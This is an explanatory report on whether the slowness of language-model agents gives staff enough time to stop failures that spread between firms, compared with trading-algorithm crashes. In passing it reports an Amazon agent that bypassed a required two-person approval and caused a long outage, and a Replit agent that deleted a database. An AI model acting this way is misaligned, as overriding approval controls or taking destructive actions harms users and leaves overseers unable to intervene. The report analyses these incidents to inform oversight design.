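# Whether Slow Language-Model Agents Leave People More Time to Stop Failures Than Trading Crashes Did

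## The intervention window and the two speeds being compared

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by having a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, choose one action after another. Companies use these agents to write software, process documents and answer customers. One company's agents can also deal with another's, for instance by placing orders, so a mistake in one company's systems can cause damage in another's. Programs that trade in millionths of a second have operated in stock markets for years and have played a part in sudden crashes. Language-model agents are far slower, but people disagree about whether this gives staff enough time to step in.

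### Language-model agents and their steps

At a developer conference, Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A language model on its own only produces text. Surrounding software turns some of that text into actions, such as running a search or submitting an order form, and returns the outcome to the model as new text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), divides the loop into planning, acting and observing, and does not count a system without the loop as an agent.

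A step is one round of the loop, from reading the input to completing one action. Step latency is the time a step takes, including the model's computation and the tool's reply. Most of a step happens in sequence. The model reads its instructions and everything that has happened so far, writes out its reasoning, and then writes the command for the tool. *SPORK* (2026), a paper on speeding up agents, explains that the command cannot go out until the model has finished writing it, and the model cannot resume until the result comes back. Much of the writing never reaches anyone outside the loop. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for language models, examined eight customer-service episodes and found that reasoning made up 86% of the text the agent produced. As a result, a step takes long enough for people to time on a clock. For example, the step latency of a GPT-5.5 agent in *SAFETY SENTRY*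 (2026) was 3.75 seconds.

### Trading algorithms

A trading algorithm is a program that sends orders to an exchange under rules its owners set beforehand. It can act quickly because it only compares a few numbers and sends a short message, without writing out any reasoning. It needs this speed because of how exchanges work.

An exchange handles orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose the price of a contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, jumps in Chicago. Funds that hold the same shares are now worth more too, but other exchanges still have offers to sell them at the old price. Every trading firm can see this at almost the same moment. The first to get an order in buys at the old price and keeps the profit, unless the seller cancels before then. A firm that arrives a microsecond (a millionth of a second) too late gets nothing, just like one that arrives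 a second too late.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured these races using nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange. The messages include failed orders, which ordinary market data omit, so they show the losers of a race as well as the winners. For an average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, a race took place about once a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. The average prize was about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimated the total at stake in the world's stock markets at around $5 billion a year. Sums like that pay for microwave links between financial centres and for computers in the same building as the exchange's own.

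Trading firms now have very little speed left to gain. According to Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025), the equipment at Eurex, its derivatives exchange, allowed no reaction faster than 2,787 nanoseconds (just under three microseconds). In the most active products, around ten firms came within 43 nanoseconds of that limit.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) compares the speed of high-frequency trading with that of TradingAgents, an open-source system in which several language-model agents discuss a trade. High-frequency trading takes less than 0.0001 seconds, while TradingAgents needed more than 240 seconds to reach one decision. That is over two million times as long, although a decision in TradingAgents takes many steps.

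### A failure that crosses between firms

A cross-organization failure starts in one organization's systems and causes harm in another's. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case from 2025. Kiro, an agent that Amazon had assigned to fix a bug, bypassed the two-person approval required for such changes and took one of Amazon's cloud services in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The people who lost the service had nothing to do with the agent.

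That case involved only one agent, but an error can also pass from one agent to another, as in this invented example. Firm A makes ventilation fans and buys the motors from three suppliers. Somebody drops a zero in its price file, which then lists a motor at €9 instead of €90. Firm A's purchasing agent has instructions to buy a year's stock whenever the price falls below €50, so it orders 10,000 motors from each supplier at the supplier's list price, which is still €90. The suppliers' agents receive a normally priced order from a known customer, accept it, and order copper wire and bearings from parts makers. Firm A has budgeted €270,000 for motors that cost €2.7 million, and it cannot pay. Unless someone intervenes, the three suppliers will be left with parts for motors that nobody wants.

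The error began as a wrong price inside firm A but reached the suppliers as an oversized order with a correct price, so a supplier who checked prices would have found nothing wrong.

Arrangements like this were still unusual in mid-2026. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted often had several agents but rarely connected them deliberately, and they limited the agents that dealt with outsiders to narrow tasks.

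### The intervention window and the response time

The intervention window is the time between the first detectable sign of a failure and the point after which nobody can prevent or undo serious harm. At firm A, it opens when the outsized orders appear in the spending records, whether or not anyone is looking at them. It closes when the suppliers can no longer cancel their parts orders. Those orders have then reached finality, the point after which the party that made a payment, trade or order cannot reverse it.

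*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) uses the same term in describing a program that checks a phone agent's actions. The window opens with the first action that the user's permission no longer explains and closes with the action that commits the violation.

Engineers who design chemical plants have worked with a similar interval for much longer. They call it process safety time. In the definition that EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* takes from an international standard, it runs from a failure in the process, or in its control system, to the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. The clock there starts with the failure itself. For a human operator this is too generous, since nobody can respond to a failure that has not yet shown, and Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, start their clock at the alarm instead. Their first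 estimate is a simple division:

time available = (value at which the hazard occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) ÷ rate of change

One of their cases is a compressor with an alarm at 80 °C and a design limit of 120 °C. If the temperature rose by 4 °C a minute (a rate chosen here for easy arithmetic), the operator would have ten minutes to respond before it reached the limit. By the same formula, a slower process or an earlier alarm would give the operator more time.

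On the other side of the comparison stands the response time, the time people need to deal with the failure. It has four parts.

- **Notice.** Someone has to see the sign and recognize it as a problem. A figure can sit on a screen for an hour before that happens.
- **Trace.** Staff have to find out where the fault started and where it has gone. With several agents in a chain, as Reid and colleagues point out, they may have to reconstruct the sequence of actions afterwards from whatever records exist.
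- **Decide.** Someone with the authority to do so has to choose between halting the agents, cancelling the orders and letting things run.
- **Stop.** The decision has to take effect everywhere it needs to. Firm A can switch off its own agent in seconds, but it has to ask the suppliers to cancel their parts orders. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could cause catastrophe, makes the general point that stopping the source may leave earlier consequences in place once the effects have spread to other systems.

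People can intervene only if the four parts together are shorter than the window:

notice + trace + decide + stop < intervention window

Akintoye and Harrow apply much the same test and name its parts "Detect-Understand-Decide-Act". The industry guideline they follow recommends giving an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. In the three hazards for which they show simulations, much less time was available, and they concluded that an alarm was not an effective safeguard against those hazards.

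People don't have to finish each step before starting the next, as the sum assumes. They can halt first and trace the problem later, which removes tracing time from the sum but means they will sometimes halt for no good reason. Automatic limits can also act before anyone has understood the problem.

Some failures leave people no time to stop them. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 documented incidents, involving systems from chatbots to coding agents, into twelve kinds by how the interaction between people and the system broke down. They call one kind "no timely intervention". In a case they describe from July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a company founder's main database, and the founder learned of the deletion only when it was complete.

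### The same failure with two outcomes

Suppose every agent in the example takes 30 seconds per step. Firm A's agent reads the wrong price at 10:00:00 and sends all three orders in a single action, finishing at 10:00:30. Each supplier's agent then needs three steps: it checks firm A's credit, accepts the order and orders the parts. Firm A's staff need 25 minutes to notice, 20 to trace the fault to the price file, 10 to decide and 15 to get the parts orders cancelled, or 70 minutes in all. The two columns below differ only in the parts makers' terms of sale.

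| Event | Parts orders cancellable until noon | Parts orders binding at once |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A's agent reads the wrong price | 10:00:00 | 10:00:00 |
| Orders go out and appear in firm A's records; window opens | 10:00:30 | 10:00:30 |
| Suppliers' agents order parts | 10:02:00 | 10:02:00 |
| Window closes | 12:00:00 | 10:02:00 |
| Staff notice | 10:25:30 | 10:25:30 |
| Staff trace the fault | 10:45:30 | 10:45:30 |
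| Staff decide to cancel | 10:55:30 | 10:55:30 |
| Stop takes effect | 11:10:30 | 11:10:30 |
| Result | 49 min 30 s to spare | 68 min 30 s too late |

The staff can stop the failure if orders are cancellable, because they have almost two hours to intervene. If orders are binding, the window is 90 seconds and closes before anyone has noticed a problem. Halting without tracing would have cut the response to 50 minutes, still far too long for the 90-second window.

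If the agents took 3 seconds per step instead of 30, the window for binding orders would shrink from 90 seconds to 9, but the window for cancellable orders would still close at noon. A 70-minute response would be in time for binding orders only if each of a supplier's three steps took more than 23 minutes.

### Three lengths of time

Arguments about slow agents often confuse the time per step, the time people need, and the duration of the whole failure. In both versions of the example, each step takes 30 seconds and people need 70 minutes. The whole failure, from the first wrong action to the last of its effects, lasts a little over 70 minutes if the staff cancel in time. If they do not, it may last weeks, until the suppliers have returned or resold their surplus parts. The longer failure is therefore the one with the much shorter window, so a long failure does not prove that people had a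 long time to stop it.

A failure can last much longer than the steps that make it up. The American stock market crash of May 2010 went on for minutes, although many of the algorithms involved acted in small fractions of a second. Comparing a language-model agent's seconds per step with a trading algorithm's microseconds therefore doesn't show how long people have to intervene or how long they take to respond.

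### The two views

One view holds that agents that take seconds or minutes for each step will also be slow to spread a failure from one organization to the next. That delay would give people time to notice the failure and stop it, whereas trading algorithms moved too fast for people to do so in a market crash.

The opposing view is that thousands of agents acting at once, each with many counterparties, move too fast for any human reviewer to keep up, even if each agent is slow. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can cascade through a system faster than a person can intervene. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, doubts that people can keep track of more than a small group of agents, perhaps fewer than ten.

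## The argument that slow agents leave people time to act

The argument that slowness gives people time starts from how a single agent works. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. An agent cannot act until its language model has finished computing, and this takes seconds.
2. When one agent's action depends on another's, it has to wait for the other to finish.
3. Business between companies adds longer waits. People approve large orders, computer systems limit how many requests they accept, and offices close at night.
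4. A failure therefore needs minutes or hours to travel from firm to firm, and people can respond within that time.

Trading algorithms have hardly any such delays, so a fault can pass between them in milliseconds.

No one prominent seems to make this argument in full. The closest is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that people can stay in control of AI. They concede that people are slow, but think this rarely matters because few jobs need fast reactions. For jobs that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools to handle the fast parts, and people keep control of the whole.

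Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to take decades to change the economy, because companies adopt new technology slowly. But slow adoption doesn't mean an agent will act slowly once a company uses it. A company might wait ten years before letting an agent place orders, and the agent might then place a thousand in a minute.

Optimists about AI in finance do not base their case on slow models either. According to a commentary on AI-driven trading published by Advisor Perspectives (2026), people will have time to step in because automatic circuit breakers pause trading when prices move too far. The argument from slowness needs separate evidence for each premise.

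### How long agents take

Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading systems built on language models. All 15 must wait for a model to compute and for outside data to arrive, and ten must also wait while their agents exchange messages. Wang and Saxena timed only TradingAgents, the most widely used of the 15. Its median time over five complete runs was more than 240 seconds per decision. Those runs used its fastest setup, with the smallest model it supports and the shortest reasoning, so a more typical setup would take longer.

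A single call to a model takes much less time. In their paper on the Exstill chip, *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) used the speed they measured for a small model on an Nvidia B300, a current data-centre chip, to estimate how long an average reasoning turn takes. For large models, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* lists how long each one takes to produce the first token (a word or part of a word) of its answer, including reasoning time.

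| Activity | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | under 0.0001 s | earlier literature, in Wang and Saxena |
| Other algorithmic trading | under 0.1 s | earlier literature, in Wang and Saxena |
| One reasoning turn, small model | 2.46 s | Manohararajah and Thangarasa |
| One step of a GPT-5.5 agent | 3.75 s | *SAFETY SENTRY* |
| Start of an answer, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.57 s | Artificial Analysis |
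| Start of an answer, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting | 198 s | Artificial Analysis |
| One decision by several agents (TradingAgents) | over 240 s | Wang and Saxena |

These times come from different tasks and machines, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Even the fastest of these language models took more than 24,000 times as long as a high-frequency trade. The first premise is therefore correct for models on ordinary hardware.

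### A chain of four firms

Suppose a mistaken order passes along a chain of four firms: a motor maker, a wire maker, a copper refinery and a supplier of chemicals. Each firm's agent reads the order it receives, takes ten steps, and sends an order of its own to the next firm. The last firm's agent finishes after

total time = firms × steps per firm × step latency + waits for people

At 20 seconds per step, each firm takes 200 seconds and the whole chain takes 800 seconds, or 13 minutes 20 seconds. Programs that needed 0.0001 seconds per step would finish the chain in 4 milliseconds. The table below also shows what happens if two of the firms require a manager's approval and each approval takes 40 minutes.

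| Step latency | No approvals | Two approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 s | 4 milliseconds | 80 min |
| 0.1 s | 4 s | 80 min 4 s |
| 6 s | 4 min | 84 min |
| 20 s | 13 min 20 s | 93 min 20 s |

The staff of the fan company in the earlier example needed 70 minutes to respond. If the first order is visible as soon as it goes out and the last order cannot be cancelled, a 70-minute response would save the last firm in every row with approvals and in no row without them. Nearly all of the time in this chain comes from the managers' approvals. Replacing the language models with trading algorithms would shorten the version with approvals by only 13 minutes.

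A long chain also protects only the firms near its end. The motor maker has placed its order after 200 seconds, however many firms come after it. The important measure for each firm is the generation time, which is the time between a fault reaching one agent and reaching the agents it deals with. If every firm sent orders to several others, the fault would reach more firms in each generation, but each generation would take just as long.

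The second premise is hard to dispute between firms, since a wire maker's agent cannot react to an order that the motor maker has not yet sent. It is weaker inside a firm. *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making* (2026) describes a trading system designed to avoid such waits. Its agents analyse the market at the same time, and a simpler way of searching past cases cut each search from about 3.1 seconds to 0.006. If the ten steps at each firm in the example were independent checks, running them at once would cut the time from 200 seconds to 20.

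### Waiting for people

This example depends heavily on the approvals, and there is little evidence about how common they will be, which weakens the argument. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024) comes closest, reporting that surveyed financial firms expected to keep a "human in the loop", especially for decisions about large amounts of capital. That leaves out smaller transactions, and it concerns investment decisions, not purchasing. An approval rule also works only if the software enforces it, and Amazon's agent Kiro bypassed one.

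Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that companies will keep requiring approval for every action. They argue that reviewing everything removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer ends up approving whatever arrives or a less careful competitor wins the business. They would rather have people monitor agents and step in when needed, with automatic limits and reversible actions. If they are right, routine orders, which are the ones that pass through a chain in minutes, will soon go through without approval.

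An approval can catch a mistaken order as well as delay it. A manager who reads the order may spot the mistake, so that nobody has to find it later in the spending records. If the manager signs without reading it, other staff still have 40 minutes to catch the mistake, but that helps only if one of them is looking.

Limits on the number of requests can slow a failure that takes many requests, but not one that takes a single request. A supplier whose system accepts 60 orders a minute would need almost three hours to accept 10,000 separate orders for one motor each, but the limit would not slow a single order for 10,000 motors.

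Closed offices can even make matters worse when agents keep working, because they lengthen the response time but not the intervention window. If a supplier's staff process orders by hand, an order that arrives on Friday evening waits until Monday, and the sender has the weekend to withdraw it. But if the supplier's agent works through the night, the order goes ahead while the people who could stop it are asleep.

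### Faster models

The most obvious objection is that language models are getting faster. How much faster depends on what a customer buys.

At ordinary prices, models' writing speed has barely changed. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) reports roughly 65 tokens per second for OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 52.8 tokens per second for Anthropic's later Claude Opus 5, which also has a fast mode about 2.5 times as fast. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* reports 78.1 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, a Chinese model.

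Special hardware has brought a much larger gain. OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark reached 1,000 tokens per second on chips from Cerebras, with bursts of up to 4,000. Until the summer of 2026, customers who wanted such speed usually had to accept a smaller or more specialized model. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that selected customers could run GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model, at up to 750 tokens per second, as much as 14 times the standard speed. In October, Cerebras and the cloud company Gimlet set a goal of up to 3,000 tokens per second, according to Lagonsin's *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* (2026).

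Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimate that their own chip, which builds the structure of one small model into the circuits, would cut the reasoning turn from 2.46 seconds on the B300 to 57 milliseconds. Nobody has manufactured the chip yet, and its models have at most 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), whereas some of the large open models they tested it alongside have trillions. The chip could still speed up a large model by drafting tokens for it to check. In simulations with one user, this made large open models write up to 6.6 times as fast.

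When a model writes 15 times as fast, an agent using it speeds up by less, because the model's computation takes only part of the agent's time. Yu and Nathan divide the time an agent spends on a task into three parts: OpenAI's servers check and prepare each request, the model computes, and the user's computer runs the tools. The servers' work used to be a small share of the total, but it became the bottleneck once the model sped up. The engineers had to redesign the connection so that the servers no longer reprocessed the whole conversation at every step, which made the agents up to 40% faster.

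Suppose that in each 20-second step of the chain, the model writes 975 tokens in 15 seconds, at 65 tokens per second, and the servers and tools take the other 5 seconds. At 975 tokens per second, the writing would take 1 second and the step 6, so the agent would work about three times as fast and the four firms would need 4 minutes instead of 13. Even if the model took no time, each step would still take 5 seconds and the chain would take 3 minutes 20 seconds.

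Faster models alone will not bring agents' response times down to milliseconds. But they could further shorten a chain of actions without approval steps, which already takes too few minutes for people to intervene.

People responding to a failure can also use fast models. OpenAI reports that its engineers use Ultrafast during outages to read logs, find likely causes and prepare repairs, which could help them trace a fault sooner. The model does less to shorten the time they spend deciding what to do, because they still make those decisions themselves.

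How much companies will pay for speed depends on how much it earns them. Stock traders spend heavily to gain microseconds, but a purchasing agent that orders motors a minute late usually gets the same motors at the same price. For shops, the value of speed is somewhere in between. OpenAI, for example, suggests using Ultrafast to answer a customer who is about to abandon a purchase. Agents will probably speed up first in finance and sales, and back-office agents may stay slow for years because nobody gains much by speeding them up.

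### Longer reasoning

Models also generate more text than they used to, which supports the argument. The most capable ones reason at length before they answer, and this can take up all the time that faster hardware saves.

Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting has the highest intelligence score on the Artificial Analysis list. It took 198 seconds to start an answer and 41.5 minutes per test task. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a light model with a far lower score, took 4.57 seconds and 1.6 minutes. Other strong models were also slow to start answering, with Kimi K3.1 Pro taking 145 seconds and Qwen4 Max taking 103.

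If every step in the four-firm chain took 198 seconds, the chain would last 132 minutes even without any approvals. The staff who needed 70 minutes would have about an hour to spare. This is the best case for the view that slow models themselves give people time to act.

That case is unlikely in routine business, however. The tests behind these figures use hard problems, and an agent checking a customer's credit does not need three minutes of thought. The maximum setting is also expensive. Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task, more than twice as much as any other model on the list. Newer models can also often do the same work with less reasoning. OpenAI reports in a guide for startups that GPT-5.6 Sol at its low reasoning setting beat GPT-5.5 at its high setting on Agents' Last Exam, a test of agents.

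Long reasoning can also run on fast hardware. A speed-up of 14 times, like the one OpenAI offers for its model, would cut 198 seconds to 14 and the 132-minute chain to about nine minutes. Steps get longer only if the amount that models write grows faster than the speed at which they write it, and a company can change both with a setting.

### Scripts that act without the model

Step latency limits an agent only while the model chooses every action, and an agent that can write and run code can leave those choices to a script. The fan company's agent could spend 20 seconds writing a script that checks the prices of 500 parts every second and orders any part whose price falls below a limit. If a price were wrongly listed below its limit, the script would order the part within a second, at any hour, without involving the model. The model's slowness would affect only how soon the agent could correct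 the script.

This objection is more serious than the one about faster models, because it removes the first premise instead of weakening it. Developers already have a reason to build such agents, because running a script costs less than calling a model repeatedly. In its guide for startups, OpenAI recommends "programmatic tool calling", in which the model writes code that uses several tools without returning to the model after each one.

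*M3FT* (2026), a paper on trading cryptocurrency futures, describes a related design. A language model writes a view of the market at set times, or when conditions change sharply, and a separate trading policy acts on it. Between these updates, the system does not call the language model. The researchers tested it on daily prices in a simulator, so their results do not show how fast such a system would trade on a real exchange, but nothing in this division of work would keep it slow.

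Finance already uses both fast and slow systems. The IMF's *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026) lists machine-learning models that produce high-frequency trading signals alongside generative AI that reads earnings calls, company filings and news. A firm could have a language model set its strategy and leave the trades to much faster programs.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend narrow automatic tools for the fast parts of a job, with people in control of the whole. A script written by an agent is also such a tool. But an engineer who builds a reactor's controls tests them for a long time before anyone switches them on, while an agent may write a script and run it within the same minute. This somewhat weakens the case for Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism. In two of the seven trading systems whose code Wang and Saxena examined, code written by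 the model runs directly on the host computer, without a sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits the damage a program can do).

Defenders of the argument can reply that a script still has to deal with slower parties. If the motor maker's agent takes 200 seconds to process an order, it takes that long however quickly the order arrives. This reply works for a chain in which each firm waits for the one before it, but not when one script sends orders to a thousand firms at once or when the receiving firms also use scripts.

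### Agents that notice danger late

Slowness also makes it harder for an agent itself to avoid harm. Wang and Saxena list three ways a delay of minutes hurts a trading agent. It decides using old prices, cuts its losses too late, and places orders that arrive after the price has moved.

Suppose an agent is told to sell a share once it has fallen 5%, and it takes four minutes to make each decision. The price starts to fall by one percentage point a minute. At minute 4, with the share down 4%, the agent begins a decision based on that figure, and at minute 8 it decides to hold. It begins again with the share down 8% and decides at minute 12 to sell. By then the loss is 12%, more than double the limit. An ordinary program that compared the price with the limit every second would have sold at minute 5.

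Real prices can fall in about the same time. In 2000, a fake press release caused the technology company Emulex to lose $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes. TradingAgents, at more than four minutes per decision, could have finished three decisions in that time. It has a risk team of agents that can overrule a dangerous trade, but the team debates by exchanging messages, so it is subject to the same delay.

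None of the 15 papers that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a way to halt trading without waiting for a language model. In the seven systems with published code, no rule outside the model limits losses or the size of a position. None of that code can send orders to a broker, so a firm would have to add that function to trade with it and could add limits at the same time.

The objection limits the argument to the agent's own mistakes, which people have more time to catch when the agent is slow. When a fast-moving danger comes from elsewhere, the agent's slowness uses up time that people might have had to respond. A simple automatic limit solves this problem and would work just as well with fast agents.

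### What to measure

The useful measure of whether agents will stay slow is the generation time in real business, which is the time between one company's agent receiving a message and another company's agent receiving the resulting order. Tokens per second is not enough to judge this, because much else happens between one firm's action and the next's. Companies that deal with each other through agents could calculate the generation time from their own logs.

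The logs should record the spread of the times as well as the average, since a failure may travel mostly through the fastest firms. They should also record the share of actions that came from a script with no call to a model. Finally, they should show how many orders waited for a person, and for how long, because the four-firm chain depended on these waits more than on anything else.

Researchers would then need to repeat the measurement on the same kinds of transaction as models improve. If models wrote ten times faster and the generation time was still many minutes, that would be good evidence that business itself keeps agents slow. If the generation time fell to seconds, the argument would fail for those transactions, regardless of the average step latency.

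The figures published so far cover only part of the time an agent takes to act. Artificial Analysis calculates its time per task by dividing the number of tokens a model writes by the speed at which it writes them, which leaves out time spent waiting for tools and people. The four-minute figure for TradingAgents comes from five runs of one system and covers only the time up to a decision, before any order reaches a market. Many papers on trading agents leave out timing, even though it matters more in trading than almost anywhere else. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 studies that tested systems by letting them trade, mostly in simulations or on past prices. Only 47 explained how the systems' orders would be carried out.

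## The argument that many agents acting at once outrun oversight

Generation time matters when a failure passes from one agent to the next. But many agents acting at once can also cause problems without passing a failure along, because they may all react to the same event or make more decisions than people can check.

Many slow agents can act quickly as a group. A thousand agents that each take 20 seconds per step complete 50 steps a second, or one every 20 milliseconds. With 200,000 agents, there would be a step every 0.0001 seconds, which is about as long as a high-frequency trade takes. This rate matters little by itself, because agents doing unrelated work do not make any single failure faster. The number of agents matters if their actions push in the same direction or if someone has to review those actions.

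### Who makes the argument

In *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum in June 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could "amplify volatility in stress". She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes, and raised the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market.

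Breeden did not say how much time people would have. Constantin (2026), in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, wrote that a rout could develop before any human had time to intervene, but the published speech does not contain those words. Breeden said that trading firms so far mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

Davenport is more worried about the number of agents. He wants governments to outlaw large swarms and suggests a limit of perhaps fewer than ten agents, but gives no calculation for it. He thinks people have to do the monitoring, whereas researchers at Google DeepMind expect agents to monitor one another.

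A 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues covers a wider set of multi-agent risks. Wang and Saxena cite it and a related research agenda as sources on threats that emerge when agents interact, such as secret collusion and the spread of poisoned data through a network.

### How many agents there are

By September 2026, the brokerage Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by agents, according to Wang and Saxena. If each of those agents made one decision every four minutes, together they would make one every 1.6 milliseconds. A single company can also run thousands of agents on one job. OpenAI set about 10,000 to work on a math problem, according to Davenport.

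AI hardware could support far more agents at once. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models, or billions on efficient open models. Companies may have work for far fewer agents than the chips could support.

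### Reacting to the same event

A common shock is an event that many agents react to at the same time, without passing anything to one another. Suppose 2,000 manufacturers use the same data service, and it publishes a copper price with a missing zero. Each manufacturer's agent checks the price every ten minutes and has instructions to stock up when copper is cheap. It needs one minute to decide and send an order. The last agent will have ordered after at most

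time between checks + time per decision = 10 + 1 = 11 minutes

It would also take up to 11 minutes with 20 manufacturers, because the agents all wait at the same time, whereas each further firm in a chain would add its own delay. The refineries therefore receive 2,000 orders in about the time that one agent needs.

People can react together too, as depositors did in the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank. Agents may react more uniformly if they use the same models and read the same information. Of the 15 trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed, all took in past prices, 14 took in news, and the published versions of 12 used a model from the GPT-4 family.

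Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, estimated how much independent judgement remains when agents manage many people's savings. If N agents have views with an average correlation of ρ, they vary together like a smaller number of independent investors:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

For large N this approaches 1 ÷ ρ. Kohli's inputs give a correlation of about 0.49, so even a million agents would count as only about two independent investors. The inputs include one provider's 80.5% share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026 and an assumption that the client's own circumstances account for 40% of the variation in an agent's views. If those circumstances accounted for 80%, the same formula would give about six investors. Both numbers are tiny beside a million, but the exact figure depends on how much of the variation comes from the client's circumstances, which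 nobody has measured.

Agents that act alike cause harm only when their shared judgement is wrong. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) replaced random traders in a simulated market with language models. When the models had sound information, the price followed the asset's true value more closely as their share of the market grew. The researchers then gave every model the same commentary, which falsely stated that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as when only random traders did. The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tested whether they would follow instructions in text they read.

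### The review backlog

Overload needs no shared mistake. It happens whenever actions that need review arrive faster than people can review them:

items per hour = agents × actions per hour × share needing review

reviews per hour = reviewers × 60 ÷ minutes per review

If the first number is larger, the difference joins the backlog every hour.

Suppose a company's agents each take 30 actions an hour, and 2% of those actions need a person's approval. Eight reviewers each spend five minutes per action, so together they can handle 96 an hour. These figures are invented because good data on review times are lacking. The table shows the review queue after an eight-hour day.

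| Agents | Items per hour | Backlog after 8 hours | Wait for the newest item | Reviewers needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | none | short | 5 |
| 200 | 120 | 192 | 2 hours | 10 |
| 400 | 240 | 1,152 | 12 hours | 20 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 4,032 | 42 hours | 50 |

Doubling the number of agents from 200 to 400 multiplies the backlog by six, because the reviewers were already at their limit and every additional item has to wait.

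The wait adds to the response time. The fan company's staff took 70 minutes to respond, including 25 to notice the orders, and could cancel the parts orders for almost two hours. If the orders had waited two hours in a queue before anyone noticed them, the response would have taken 165 minutes and missed the cancellation deadline. With 200 agents, the queue becomes too long to meet that deadline after about five hours of work.

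Even a team with some spare capacity can fall behind, since items do not arrive evenly. For one reviewer who takes five minutes on average, with random arrivals and review times that vary a good deal, standard queueing theory gives

average wait = 5 minutes × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that is busy. At 80% the average wait is 20 minutes, and at 95% it is 95 minutes.

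Slower agents reduce the load on reviewers, because the amount of review work depends on the number of agents divided by the time each action takes. If each action takes twice as long, a company can run twice as many agents with the same backlog. Slowness therefore gives no lasting protection if companies respond to it by running more agents.

Davenport's limit depends on what share of agents' actions a person must review. If each agent took 30 actions an hour and one person checked them all, overseeing ten agents would leave 12 seconds per action. If only 2% of actions needed a five-minute review, one person could oversee 20 agents. If a good automatic filter cut that share to 0.2%, five reviewers could oversee 1,000 agents, provided the filter did not let through the mistakes that mattered.

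Reviewing faster is a poor solution. Wang and Saxena note that people tend to accept wrong advice from software, and argue that someone who approves a hundred correct drafts a day is unlikely to catch the one bad one.

A common shock can also overload a team that copes well on ordinary days. If 400 agents each send one item within four minutes, eight reviewers need more than four hours to clear them, even if nothing else arrives. However, the 400 items have the same cause, so a reviewer who recognizes it can halt all the agents with one decision, provided someone sees enough of the items together to notice the pattern.

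### Each company sees only its own part

When the items belong to different companies, there may be nobody who can see the pattern. Suppose the fan company's agent had split its 30,000 motors among 300 suppliers instead of three. Each supplier would have received an ordinary-looking order for 100 motors at the normal price, and only the fan company could have added the orders up. In the copper example, no manufacturer could have added them up, because each placed only one.

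A failure also takes longer to stop when it involves many counterparties. If cancelling an order takes a five-minute call, one employee needs 15 minutes to reach three suppliers and 25 hours to reach 300. A supplier cannot start cancelling its own parts orders until it gets the call, unless it has already noticed something wrong.

Kohli makes the same point about wealth managers. Each firm can have diversified portfolios and sensible limits while all the firms' agents sell together, so a supervisor needs to measure trading across all of them. Breeden likewise asks not only whether each firm uses its models properly but also whether the financial system can observe and contain what the agents do. A firm that notices a problem may also lack the means to act. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of American banks had no kill switch for AI models or no procedure for reporting the models'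 failures.

### A simulated market with up to 800 agents

The most detailed test of a common shock is a market simulation by Wang and Saxena. They first measured how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade. Each model was given each of 108 market descriptions three times. In every description, the model owned 300 shares and had to buy, sell or hold. The descriptions varied the stock, the recent price change and whether the position was losing money. Half included an unsourced report that American regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

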